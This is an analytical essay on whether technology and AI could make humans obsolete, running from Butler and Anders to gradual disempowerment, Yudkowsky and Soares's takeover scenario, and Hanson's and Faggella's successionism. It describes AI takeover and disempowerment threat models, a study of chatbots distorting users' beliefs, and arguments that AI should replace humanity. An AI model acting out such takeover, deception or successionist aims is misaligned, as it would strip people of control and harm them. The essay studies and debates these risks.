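# Will technology make humans obsolete? The arguments, and what drives the concern

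## What it would mean for people to become obsolete

Human obsolescence is the idea that machines could leave people with no role that the world needs them to fill. Writers have argued about it since the middle of the nineteenth century, first over steam engines, later over automated factories and robots, and now mostly over artificial intelligence (AI). Some think obsolescence is a real danger that people should act to prevent. Others accept or welcome it because they think machines could be worthy successors. A third group expects people to stay useful whatever machines learn to do. Writers also disagree about whether the fear of obsolescence is foresight or only attachment to the familiar.

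### Four meanings of "obsolete"

A tool becomes obsolete when something else does its job better or more cheaply. The word is less clear when applied to people, who do not have a purpose in the way a tool does, and writers use it to describe at least four different conditions.

People become economically obsolete when they can no longer earn a living by working because machines do the work for less. A translator's fees might fall below her rent because software does the same work for pennies. If she can retrain as a nurse, only her trade is obsolete, though she has had a few hard years. She is economically obsolete only if she also can't earn a living from nursing or any other job she could learn, because machines do those for less too.

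People become politically obsolete when states, firms and cultures no longer need their participation, and people lose influence over them as a result. A government that draws its revenue from automated mines and keeps order with automated police has little reason to fear a general strike, even if its citizens still vote.

Succession is the replacement of humanity by machines as the beings that shape the future, whether or not any humans survive. For example, succession would have happened if machines spread to other stars and decided what to build there while a few million people continued to live on Earth, even if no one died as a result.

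People could also lose their sense of purpose, which is a more private loss. A surgeon who keeps her salary and her vote may still see no point in going to work if she knows that every one of her patients would do better with a machine operating instead.

These conditions don't always occur together. *Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagines governments taxing robot industries and supporting the human population "in high style" on the proceeds. Nobody in that world needs a job, but people still have a great deal of power because they can tax the robots. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), the oldest text in the debate, describes the opposite case, in which people are comfortable but have no say. Butler expected people to live under the machines much as horses and dogs live under people, and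 to be better off for it.

Confusion arises when a writer names one condition but argues for another. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) is mainly about existential risk, including the possibility that a superintelligent system would use up the planet's resources without regard for whether humans exist. That could happen while people still had full employment and healthy elections, and machines could also make everyone redundant without harming anyone.

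### From steam engines to mind children

Butler was living in New Zealand when he sent his letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machines. He observed that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, while animals and plants had barely changed. He suggested that human use shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things, because people keep the designs that serve them and drop the rest. Clocks, for example, might one day go extinct as watches replaced them. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would be to them what intellect had been to humanity. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

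It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this, since he jokes in the same letter about the courtship of steam engines. But he worked the picture out with some care. The machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed, repair and, above all, reproduce them. So people in Butler's future have lost their supremacy but still have plenty of work.

Butler ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this seems impossible, human servitude has already begun. But depending on machines does not by itself make people their servants, any more than depending on farms makes people servants of wheat. Butler returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a society that has destroyed most of its machines.

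Günther Anders (1902–1992) was more interested in how people feel beside machines than in what machines might become. A German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis and spent fourteen years in American exile, he published the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* in German in 1956. A full English translation did not appear until 2025. The book's best-known idea is "Promethean shame", the shame people feel before the quality of the things they have made. Anders named it after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth. As Toscano recounts in *The Promethean Gap*, Anders traced the idea to a friend's remarks on a guided tour of a Californian factory during the war. He decided that the friend was ashamed of "having become instead of having been made", since a body lacks a machine's design and spare parts. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* describes the feeling as a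 wish to be repairable and replaceable, and notes that a person can have it with no other human or god watching.

Anders thought a computer would bring the feeling out sharply, because the machine "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Carr (2026), in *AI smog rolls in*, extends this idea to AI that produces text and images. He argues that writers who use it lose their pride in the result, while those who refuse it are still suspected of using it. His example is the thriller novelist Andrea Bartz, who expects readers to ask whether she wrote her own books. Bartz still has her readers and her career, so this is at most the private kind of obsolescence.

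The shame rests on what Anders called the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, shows how much the hydrogen bomb shaped this idea. People could build the bomb but could not picture what it would do or mourn deaths on that scale. On this account, human beings are out of date because their conscience and imagination have stood still while their products advanced. This does not fit neatly under any of the four conditions, since a person could suffer from the gap while having a job, a vote and a firm sense of purpose, as perhaps the people who built the bomb did.

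Anders offers little that a social scientist would count as evidence. He defended exaggeration as a method, arguing that some phenomena stay invisible until somebody magnifies them. When his account of shame persuades readers, it does so because they recognise themselves in it. Dawsey criticises Anders for blaming mechanisation for the human predicament while saying little about who owns the machines or what the owners want from them. If Dawsey is right, some of what people feel as inferiority to machines is really a lack of power over the people who own them.

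In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) forecast machines of human-equivalent intelligence within forty years, or by 2028. *Moravec's Mind Age* (1997), a review by Tom Easton, outlines the rest of the book: within about fifty years people would be able to transfer their minds into computers, and machine intelligence might replace the biological kind. Moravec extrapolated from past progress. In his paper *After Life*, he likened the machinery of 1900 to bacteria and that of the century's end to insects. He then compared the retina with computer operations that do roughly the same job, to estimate how far machines still had to go. Once machines caught up, he expected them to design more intelligent successors, and culture to leave its Darwinian origins behind.

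Hans Moravec said the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (*All quotes from Hans Moravec*, organism.earth), though he denied that this amounted to oblivion. The word "progeny" matters because parents do not usually count it a defeat when their children outlive them. If robots are children in the relevant sense, succession looks like ordinary inheritance. A successionist, someone who holds that succession by AI would be acceptable or good, can start from that comparison. The idea still has an audience. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) relays one guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about biological procreation, because people could upload their minds instead.

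### Joy and the Kaczynski passage

Joy read Moravec with alarm and objected that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of machines, because his early software grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and in 2000 he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped to found.

Joy's unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil was saying that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle was objecting that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out, on the next page, to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people over seventeen years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

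Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. He concludes that systems of machines would then do all the work and no human effort would be necessary. Economists dispute that step, since a less able producer may still have something worth trading. In Kaczynski's scenario, either the machines make their own decisions or people keep control of them.

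Kaczynski imagines a scenario in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. The machines don't revolt, and people don't deliberately surrender control. Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until the decisions that keep it running are beyond human ability. By then nobody can switch the machines off, because people depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide". The scenario is hard to dismiss because each step is sensible for the person who takes it. Later writers call such a drift gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

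In Kaczynski's account, if people keep control of the machines, the average man will run his own car and computer while a tiny elite runs the large systems. He believed that this was already true, but he expected better techniques to tighten the elite's grip, and he expected the masses to become "superfluous" once nobody needed their work. Their fate would then depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might simply kill them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would meet everyone's physical needs, provide wholesome hobbies and treat dissatisfaction as an illness to be cured. Kaczynski allowed that people living this way might be happy, but they would have "the status of domestic animals". Butler had made the same comparison almost cheerfully, though he imagined machines as the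 keepers rather than a human elite.

Kaczynski's weak point is his claim that a tiny elite will control the large systems. He gives no argument for it, and he doesn't consider in the passage that the public might tax the machines or own them in common. Moravec, whose later book *Robot* Joy read at around the same time, does allow for that possibility. He compared people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out within a few thousand years after better-equipped mammals arrived from the north over a land bridge. He thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the prices of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford them. But markets are not completely free, and he expected taxes and laws to delay this.

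Joy feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms, as well as robotics. He thought self-replication set all three apart from earlier dangers. A bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many". An engineered plague would spread by itself. Microscopic replicators might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust, a prospect that people in the field called "gray goo". An intelligent robot, which he thought possible by 2030, could make evolved copies of itself and so start a new species. Joy also worried that small groups might be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

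Plagues and gray goo could kill people, but they have little to do with obsolescence because they would not take over human work. Joy does not separate the two fears. He thought the breakthrough that would make gray goo possible was quite likely by 2020, and it did not happen, but doubts about gray goo are not yet a reason to discount the argument about robots. Self-replication does matter to obsolescence, for a reason that goes back to Butler. He thought machines would have to treat people well because only people could reproduce them. Robots that build robots would remove that protection.

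Joy rejected flight into space because it would leave most people behind and the danger might follow those who left. He also rejected defensive shields, because an artificial immune system against replicators could itself attack the biosphere. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, together with the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. He wanted a similar verification system on a far larger scale, and a code of conduct that would oblige scientists and engineers to blow the whistle. The precedent is too weak to support his proposal, because robotics and genetic engineering have enormous consumer markets, which biological weapons never had. Joy also admits that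 the military and commercial uses of the new technologies cannot be cleanly separated.

### Whether it is likely, and why people worry

Joy's essay combines argument with confession. He writes about his unease, his grandmother's distrust of antibiotics and a half-remembered novel about a vengeful biologist. Readers can therefore ask both whether obsolescence is likely, in any of its senses, and why Joy and others worry about it as much as they do. The likelihood depends on what machines can do, what they cost, who owns them and which laws bind the owners. The worry may come partly from those facts, but also from temperament, stories and perhaps status quo bias, a tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing state of affairs.

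People confuse whether they will get used to a change with whether it is a loss. When Joy took his fears to Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel supercomputers, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may well be right about how people will feel, but they could get used to the changes and still have lost something, like the contented hobbyists in Kaczynski's passage.

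Explaining why people worry about becoming obsolete cannot settle how likely it is, because people can fear a real danger for a bad reason. A man whose grandmother drowned may fear rivers more than flood maps justify, but the river may still flood. Joy, for example, called Kaczynski "criminally insane" and a Luddite, after the English workers who smashed textile machinery, but granted that the label "does not dismiss his argument".

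Explanations of this kind have some force. If the only evidence for a danger is that it feels dangerous, showing that people would feel this whether or not the danger was real removes that evidence. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less trust if its cause has no connection with its truth. But Kaczynski's account of the drift into dependence does not rest on a feeling, so refuting it requires finding a faulty step in the argument.

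Joy attributed the general lack of alarm to a bias toward "instant familiarity and unquestioning acceptance" of new things, and to money, since there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". He may have been right about both, and his opponents may have been right that he was anxious, but the reasons people feel calm or worried are not evidence about robots.

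## The view that people could lose their place and should prevent it

In the passage that alarmed Joy, Kaczynski described people drifting into dependence on machines, but he said little about what would happen to wages, taxes or elections as this happened. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors address those effects in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most developed case for treating obsolescence as a danger. They argue that people could lose control of the future without any machine rebelling, because economies, governments and cultures would slowly stop needing them. They think the loss could be permanent and that people should try to prevent it.

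### The six claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* begins by claiming that large social systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, finds even this too generous. He thinks existing systems often serve people badly and survive anyway because modern societies have so much to spare.

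The paper's second claim is that people keep these systems aligned explicitly, when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly, just by being needed. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to keep them well enough to come to work, and a king who despises peasants still needs them to bring in the harvest and fight his wars. The paper calls this implicit alignment and suggests that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

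The authors also argue that if a system comes to rely less on human work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of control, and the system may drift away from what they want. Their fourth claim is that AI will act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a social media company that earns more when its users stay up scrolling could use AI to keep them up later. Their fifth claim is that the systems affect one another, so trouble in one worsens trouble in the others. Finally, they argue that if several systems drift at once, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

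Mowshowitz points out that people could lose their place even if every AI understood and followed its instructions and none colluded with another.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on machines is not enough to meet that definition. People could meet it, and so be politically obsolete, while remaining numerous and prosperous.

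The argument depends mainly on implicit alignment. Kulveit, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, sums up the thesis by saying that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful. This may overstate the role of usefulness, since rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work. Kulveit could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to retire themselves, and that pensioners vote in states which still need workers. Both points seem right, but they leave open how much of the spending comes from affection or a sense of fairness, which might outlast people's usefulness.

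### The economy

People now do most of the work and make most of the decisions about what to produce and buy. Because they spend their wages, firms have a reason to supply the food, houses and films they like. If AI did most of this work for less, wages would fall as a share of income, though economists dispute how far. AI systems would also take over much of the buying and investing. Firms might then sell more and more of their output to other automated firms, and consumers would have less influence over what firms make because they would have less to spend.

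Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild form of this, in which people live at least as well as they do today but direct a shrinking share of a growing economy. In a severe form, automated firms outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, much as Moravec feared.

One objection is that people would still own capital. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs did earn wages, he thinks competition among easily copied AIs might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson expects wealth to concentrate in a few hands, but he doesn't see why every human would lose out.

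Kulveit replied in a comment, *Also Very Rough Response*, that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. A co-author added in the same thread that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. So people who live on investments or benefits depend more on the state than people who live on wages. The co-author also noted that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three leading AI companies, so ordinary savers could miss much of the new wealth.

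These replies show that the economic question becomes a political one, because owners who earn no wages need a government that will protect them. They don't establish that AIs would end up owning the economy.

### The state, and the comparison with oil

A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to this need. In their scenario, taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, software replaces officials, and automated surveillance and weapons replace many of the people who now keep order. Citizens can still vote, but elected politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is. Replacing human police also weakens the vote, because a government has to be more careful when its officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes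 their neighbours.

States that live on income from a resource such as oil, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test of whether people could lose their place. When a government can fund itself by selling oil, it has less need of productive citizens and less reason to bargain with them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, expect the same to happen if states come to draw most of their revenue from AI capital. They want governments to tax the use of AI models early, before losing the incentive to look after their people.

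Norway is the standard counterexample. It has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, and OsloMet's *We need to imagine a more sustainable future for Norway's welfare state* describes how the country put its resource profits into universal health care and social safety nets. But Norway was a settled democracy long before it found oil in the North Sea, so its voters could decide what happened to the money. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when its oil began to flow, so it is hard to say how much the oil contributed to the king's power. The two cases suggest that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a lot.

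The comparison with oil states also fails in a way that makes the AI case look worse. Oil can pay for a government, but oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and Norway still needs its people to work and pay tax. No country has yet had a source of revenue that could also replace its army. Mowshowitz doubts that taxation matters much to representation. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or refuse to do the work, which oil money alone does not take away.

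Kulveit offers the British monarchy as evidence that formal power can become empty. The tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king cannot set the rates or spend the money. Another participant in the thread objected that the monarchy did not lose its power gradually. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to Charles and to Louis XVI of France. This is a good objection to the idea that power is lost unnoticed, but the monarchy still shows that a ruler can keep the title and the palace after losing power. Voters might likewise keep the right to vote after it stops giving them power.

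### Culture

People make culture, pass it on and pay attention to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has kept harmful ideas within limits, because an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, have almost died out. An ideology that AI systems wrote and spread among themselves would not face that limit. Long before then, people might get most of their news, stories and companionship from AI. They would have less influence over culture through what they pay attention to, because companies could learn precisely how to hold their attention and because some of the audience would be machines.

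Davidson thinks people could still steer culture as its consumers, because those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit replies that culture forms the preferences consumers bring to the market, so whoever produces most of it also shapes the demand. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in the United States and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people behind the accounts. Davidson answers that humans would own the AIs that produced the culture, and that Musk remains very productive whatever he reads.

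Someone else in the thread raised a better objection, I think it fair to say, than either man's Musk example can meet.

The court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because hardly anyone on the king's side was as witty. AI would make witty content easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only one per cent of all content, they might make it about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it. This would fail if people came to prefer the other content, as Kulveit worries they will, but he would need to show why they would.

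*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further than Kulveit and treats culture as the place where disempowerment starts, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but it cites only a 2014 essay, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

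### How one loss speeds the others

Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI and its profits rise. It can spend some of the money lobbying against a tax on automation and some on advertisements that make automation look modern and safe. The drivers have less money to lobby with and can no longer threaten to strike. This makes it easier for the next company to replace its drivers.

Fixes can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on it just as it needs them less. If it protects them from manipulative content, it gains power over what they read. Kulveit calls this a shell game. People who hear about the economic danger tell him the state will handle it, and when he explains that the state is also at risk, they trust culture or democracy instead.

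Davidson asks why the three domains would not reinforce one another for the better, given that they start in fairly good shape. Links between systems can spread health as well as damage, so we can't conclude from the links alone that things will get worse. Kulveit's best answer is that one pressure, the falling need for people, acts on all three domains at once. The argument therefore depends on how strong that pressure is in each domain, but Kulveit and his co-authors describe the pressure more than they measure it.

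Davidson's most serious doubt is whether the dozens of people in charge of the few governments and companies that lead in AI would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though engineers have made AI trustworthy, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong aims. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, or might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards. Davidson may well be right about the leaders, but he accepts that most people could lose their influence, and it would make little difference to them whether a small elite kept its own.

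### The faster version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear a quicker disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what those systems will end up wanting. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, would probably have aims that did not involve people. It would use the planet's matter and energy for those aims, and people would die because they were in the way, even if the AI did not hate them. In this version the AI defies its makers, whereas in Kulveit's it can obey them throughout. Making AI reliably obedient would therefore avert the fast disaster but still leave people facing the slow one. Mowshowitz calls these Phase 1 and Phase 2, and reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the slow one might take only five to ten years.

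### What chatbot conversations show

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of whether AI assistants disempower the people who use them. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when the study came out, and the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

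The researchers looked for three things that could go wrong in a conversation. The AI might distort a user's picture of reality, or the user might hand over moral judgments to it or let it make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's grades were within one grade of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-grade scale.

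Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for instance, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the harm, since someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

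The risk was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users rated the risky conversations higher than average. They also approved of conversations in which they seemed to have taken on false beliefs, but gave low ratings to those in which they had acted against their values, perhaps because they had noticed doing so.

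The study bears on only part of Kulveit's thesis. Sharma and colleagues measured whether people understood their situation and acted on their own values within a single conversation. Kulveit is concerned with whether institutions need people, and Sharma and colleagues accept that his scenario could unfold with or without the harms they measured. A programmer who uses Claude sensibly would count as safe in their data even if the programmer's company then stopped hiring programmers. They suggest one link between the two concerns but did not test it. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that no longer reflects anyone's values. The ratings are the most relevant finding. If a company trains its AI to win approval, and users approve of conversations that mislead them, the company has the kind of incentive that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow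 too well. However, in a small test on artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged such behaviour.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the ways societies push back. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but ignore feedback that would slow it. In their scenario, people do very little as their influence disappears, which he thinks history makes implausible. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers in the Swing Riots of the 1830s broke threshing machines, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise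 better than weavers could.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union protecting workers more than the United States does and China controlling AI more tightly. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a "social singularity", his term for a social upheaval that changes or stops AI's development. He grants that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

He is right that the scenario needs more conflict, but his examples also support Kulveit's argument. The Luddites lost, and human soldiers helped to put them down. The Hollywood writers had more bargaining power because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get good ones elsewhere. Strikes work when somebody needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will fade. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early. Differences between countries might not last either,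 if countries that kept people in charge fell behind the rest, though that depends on how large an advantage the rest gained.

Davidson would rather wait, arguing that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that they might not respond, because governments rush to deal with visible emergencies and neglect slow losses. Kulveit adds that the AI that people hope will help them later will come from powerful companies and governments, and may serve those institutions first.

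### What prevention would involve

Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments start by measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They suggest taxing AI revenue and sharing the proceeds, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and restricting what AIs can own. They also want people to have AI delegates that argue for their interests. But they admit that such limits cost money, that firms will try to get around them, and that a country that adopts them alone may weaken itself. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

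Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic about oversight. He thinks a human supervisor who can't follow the AI's reasoning, and who knows that arguing with it slows everyone down, will probably approve whatever it recommends or lose the job to someone who does. Davidson objects to the aim of keeping people in charge. He thinks refusing to let an AI decide could be a grave mistake if people had strong evidence that it was both wiser than they were and on their side.

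## The view that machine successors should be accepted

Tom Davidson thinks people might sometimes do better to let a wiser AI decide. Others would let machines inherit the future altogether. Some of them think strangers will inherit it with or without AI, and some think machines could be worth more than people.

### Hanson's argument from cultural change

In April 2023, when ChatGPT had recently made many people nervous, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. He starts from three premises. First, anthropologists have shown that culture can shape people very strongly, so a child will accept polygamy or ancestor worship if everyone around her does. Second, cultures have changed enormously over the last 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Third, past trends and theory suggest that this pace will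 rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so.

Twenty years of change at fifty times today's rate would equal a thousand years at the current rate. Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even if they are all human. AI researchers call a system "unaligned" when its aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve, and Hanson thinks our descendants will be unaligned in the same sense. If the change comes soon enough, people alive today will have to share the world with these descendants, who will be stronger in any conflict.

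The argument depends heavily on culture keeping pace with the economy, but a rough match still allows some values to change much more slowly than others. Industrial society changed what people think about kings and slavery, but parents still love their children. If the values people care about most are the ones that change slowly, they might largely survive a fiftyfold increase in the rate of economic change.

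Hanson compares this future with a sudden takeover, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He concedes three differences. First, engineers would make the AI from metal and mathematics, whereas human descendants come from sex and parenting, though he doubts that this can matter so much. Second, the takeover would be much faster, though he finds that speed implausible. Third, a single AI would be less likely than a world of new people to respect the property of the old ones. In the slower future, people who had fallen behind might at least retire on their investments, though Hanson says this is far from assured.

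Hanson's list leaves out killing. The ancient Athenians' values disappeared because the Athenians grew old and later generations came to think differently. An AI takeover could kill everyone now living, and a person can object to that without minding that her great-grandchildren will have different values. Hanson responds by asking how sure people are that human descendants would spare them, if those descendants were powerful and had changed as much in a decade as people now change in a thousand years. That is a fair question, but it adds a worry about fast-changing humans without reducing the worry about AI.

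In a longer essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson explains why he expects AIs to be peaceful. He expects many firms to supply many competing AIs, and the firms and their customers to choose, in effect, what those AIs value. A firm whose AI misbehaves will usually suffer most of the harm, so it has good reason to test for misbehaviour. He also thinks fear does more than kindness to stop people from robbing one another. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings, but they fear being punished, and they fear that whoever joins the first such raid may be the target of the next. Hanson expects similar fears to restrain AIs.

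AIs might still grow richer than people by lawful means, since they could be more patient and productive. People could then live comfortably but "no longer be at the center of running our civilization". Hanson sees no injustice in this if the AIs earn their position under the rules that now decide which humans run things. He worries more about a sudden transition, in which people who own neither AIs nor the hardware, land and energy that AIs need could lose their wages and starve. He suggests they buy insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if robots take most jobs.

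This is a mild successionist position. Hanson accepts that machines, which he calls our descendants in a sense drawn largely from evolutionary theory, will come to run things, and he asks only that they do so legally. But machines that run things could also change the law, and the retired humans in Hanson's scenario would depend on them not to.

### Whether fear of AI is a prejudice

If future humans would be as strange as AIs, people's greater fear of AIs needs another explanation. Hanson blames "othering", by which he means marking out a group for suspicion, hostility or domination. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, people who worry about AI think AIs are more likely than future humans to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to fill the future with things of no value. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both counts. If he is right, their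 greater fear of AIs is only partiality for their own group.

Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. If Bob, unlike his neighbours, likes to murder people, parents who keep their babies away from him are not bigots. The people most worried about AI also do not object to minds made of silicon. Carlsmith says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and those who think like him are generally happy to care about the welfare of a conscious machine. He also points out that everyone draws lines somewhere, since we need to explain why a person may own a laptop but not a slave.

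So the charge of prejudice holds only if AIs would not behave like Bob. Hanson expects AIs to think roughly as people do because they will have to fill roles that people designed for one another. Carlsmith thinks this inference is hasty, because an AI could fit smoothly into an office without sharing its colleagues' values, as a spy does. He also doubts that the law would restrain AIs once they held most of the hard power, and he seems clearly right about this. The threat of prison protects retired people because the police are stronger than anyone who might rob them.

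One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on different grounds, arguing that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they don't see themselves as being on the same side. AIs might be just as divided, and a fight over power might have humans and AIs on both sides. Another reader replied that these divisions might not help humans much if none of the AIs was reliably on our side. Whether they would help depends on how many AIs people can trust, and neither Hanson nor his defender shows how many that is.

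Carlsmith finds Hanson's claims about future humans more interesting, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they thought it over. But if Hanson is right that the future will by default belong to people whose world we would find worthless even after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it, which seems to be the opposite of what Hanson concludes.

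Hanson has compared such control to brainwashing. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to another button, which creates the more conventionally moral Bill, has done nothing to Sally's mind, because Sally never existed.

Hanson also points out that we are glad the Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone would be glad of the process that gave them their values. If people carelessly created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad that nobody had interfered. Carlsmith would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad of how values changed. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, but if someone could have shown him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would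 have been a mistake by his own standards. This view of moral change is comforting, but Hanson cannot use it, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed.

Carlsmith does not treat this as a complete victory. He feels uneasy about controlling what future people will value, and he thinks people who work on AI alignment should feel the same unease about controlling AIs.

### The argument for a worthy successor

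Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, makes the much bolder case that people should build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that they would gladly let it decide the future of life. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American policy on AI.

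Faggella suspects that nothing in the universe is rarer or more valuable than consciousness, which lets a being have experiences and matter morally. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. In his view, the flame is what matters, and people matter because they carry it. If AI could carry it much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he thinks people should let it. He told the audience that they could tie their morals forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

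People who hold that conscious experience is what matters will find this hard to dismiss. Most of them already think a dog's suffering counts even though a dog isn't human, so it would be odd to say that a machine's joy could never count because the machine has no cells. If even a small amount of machine joy counts for something, an enormous amount might count for more than everything people have ever felt.

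But the argument depends on the machines being conscious, and nobody knows how to test for that. If people were replaced by machines that only behaved as if they felt something, consciousness would be lost. Faggella could answer that such a machine would not be a worthy successor. That is true by his definition, but people would then have to settle one of the hardest questions in philosophy before handing anything over.

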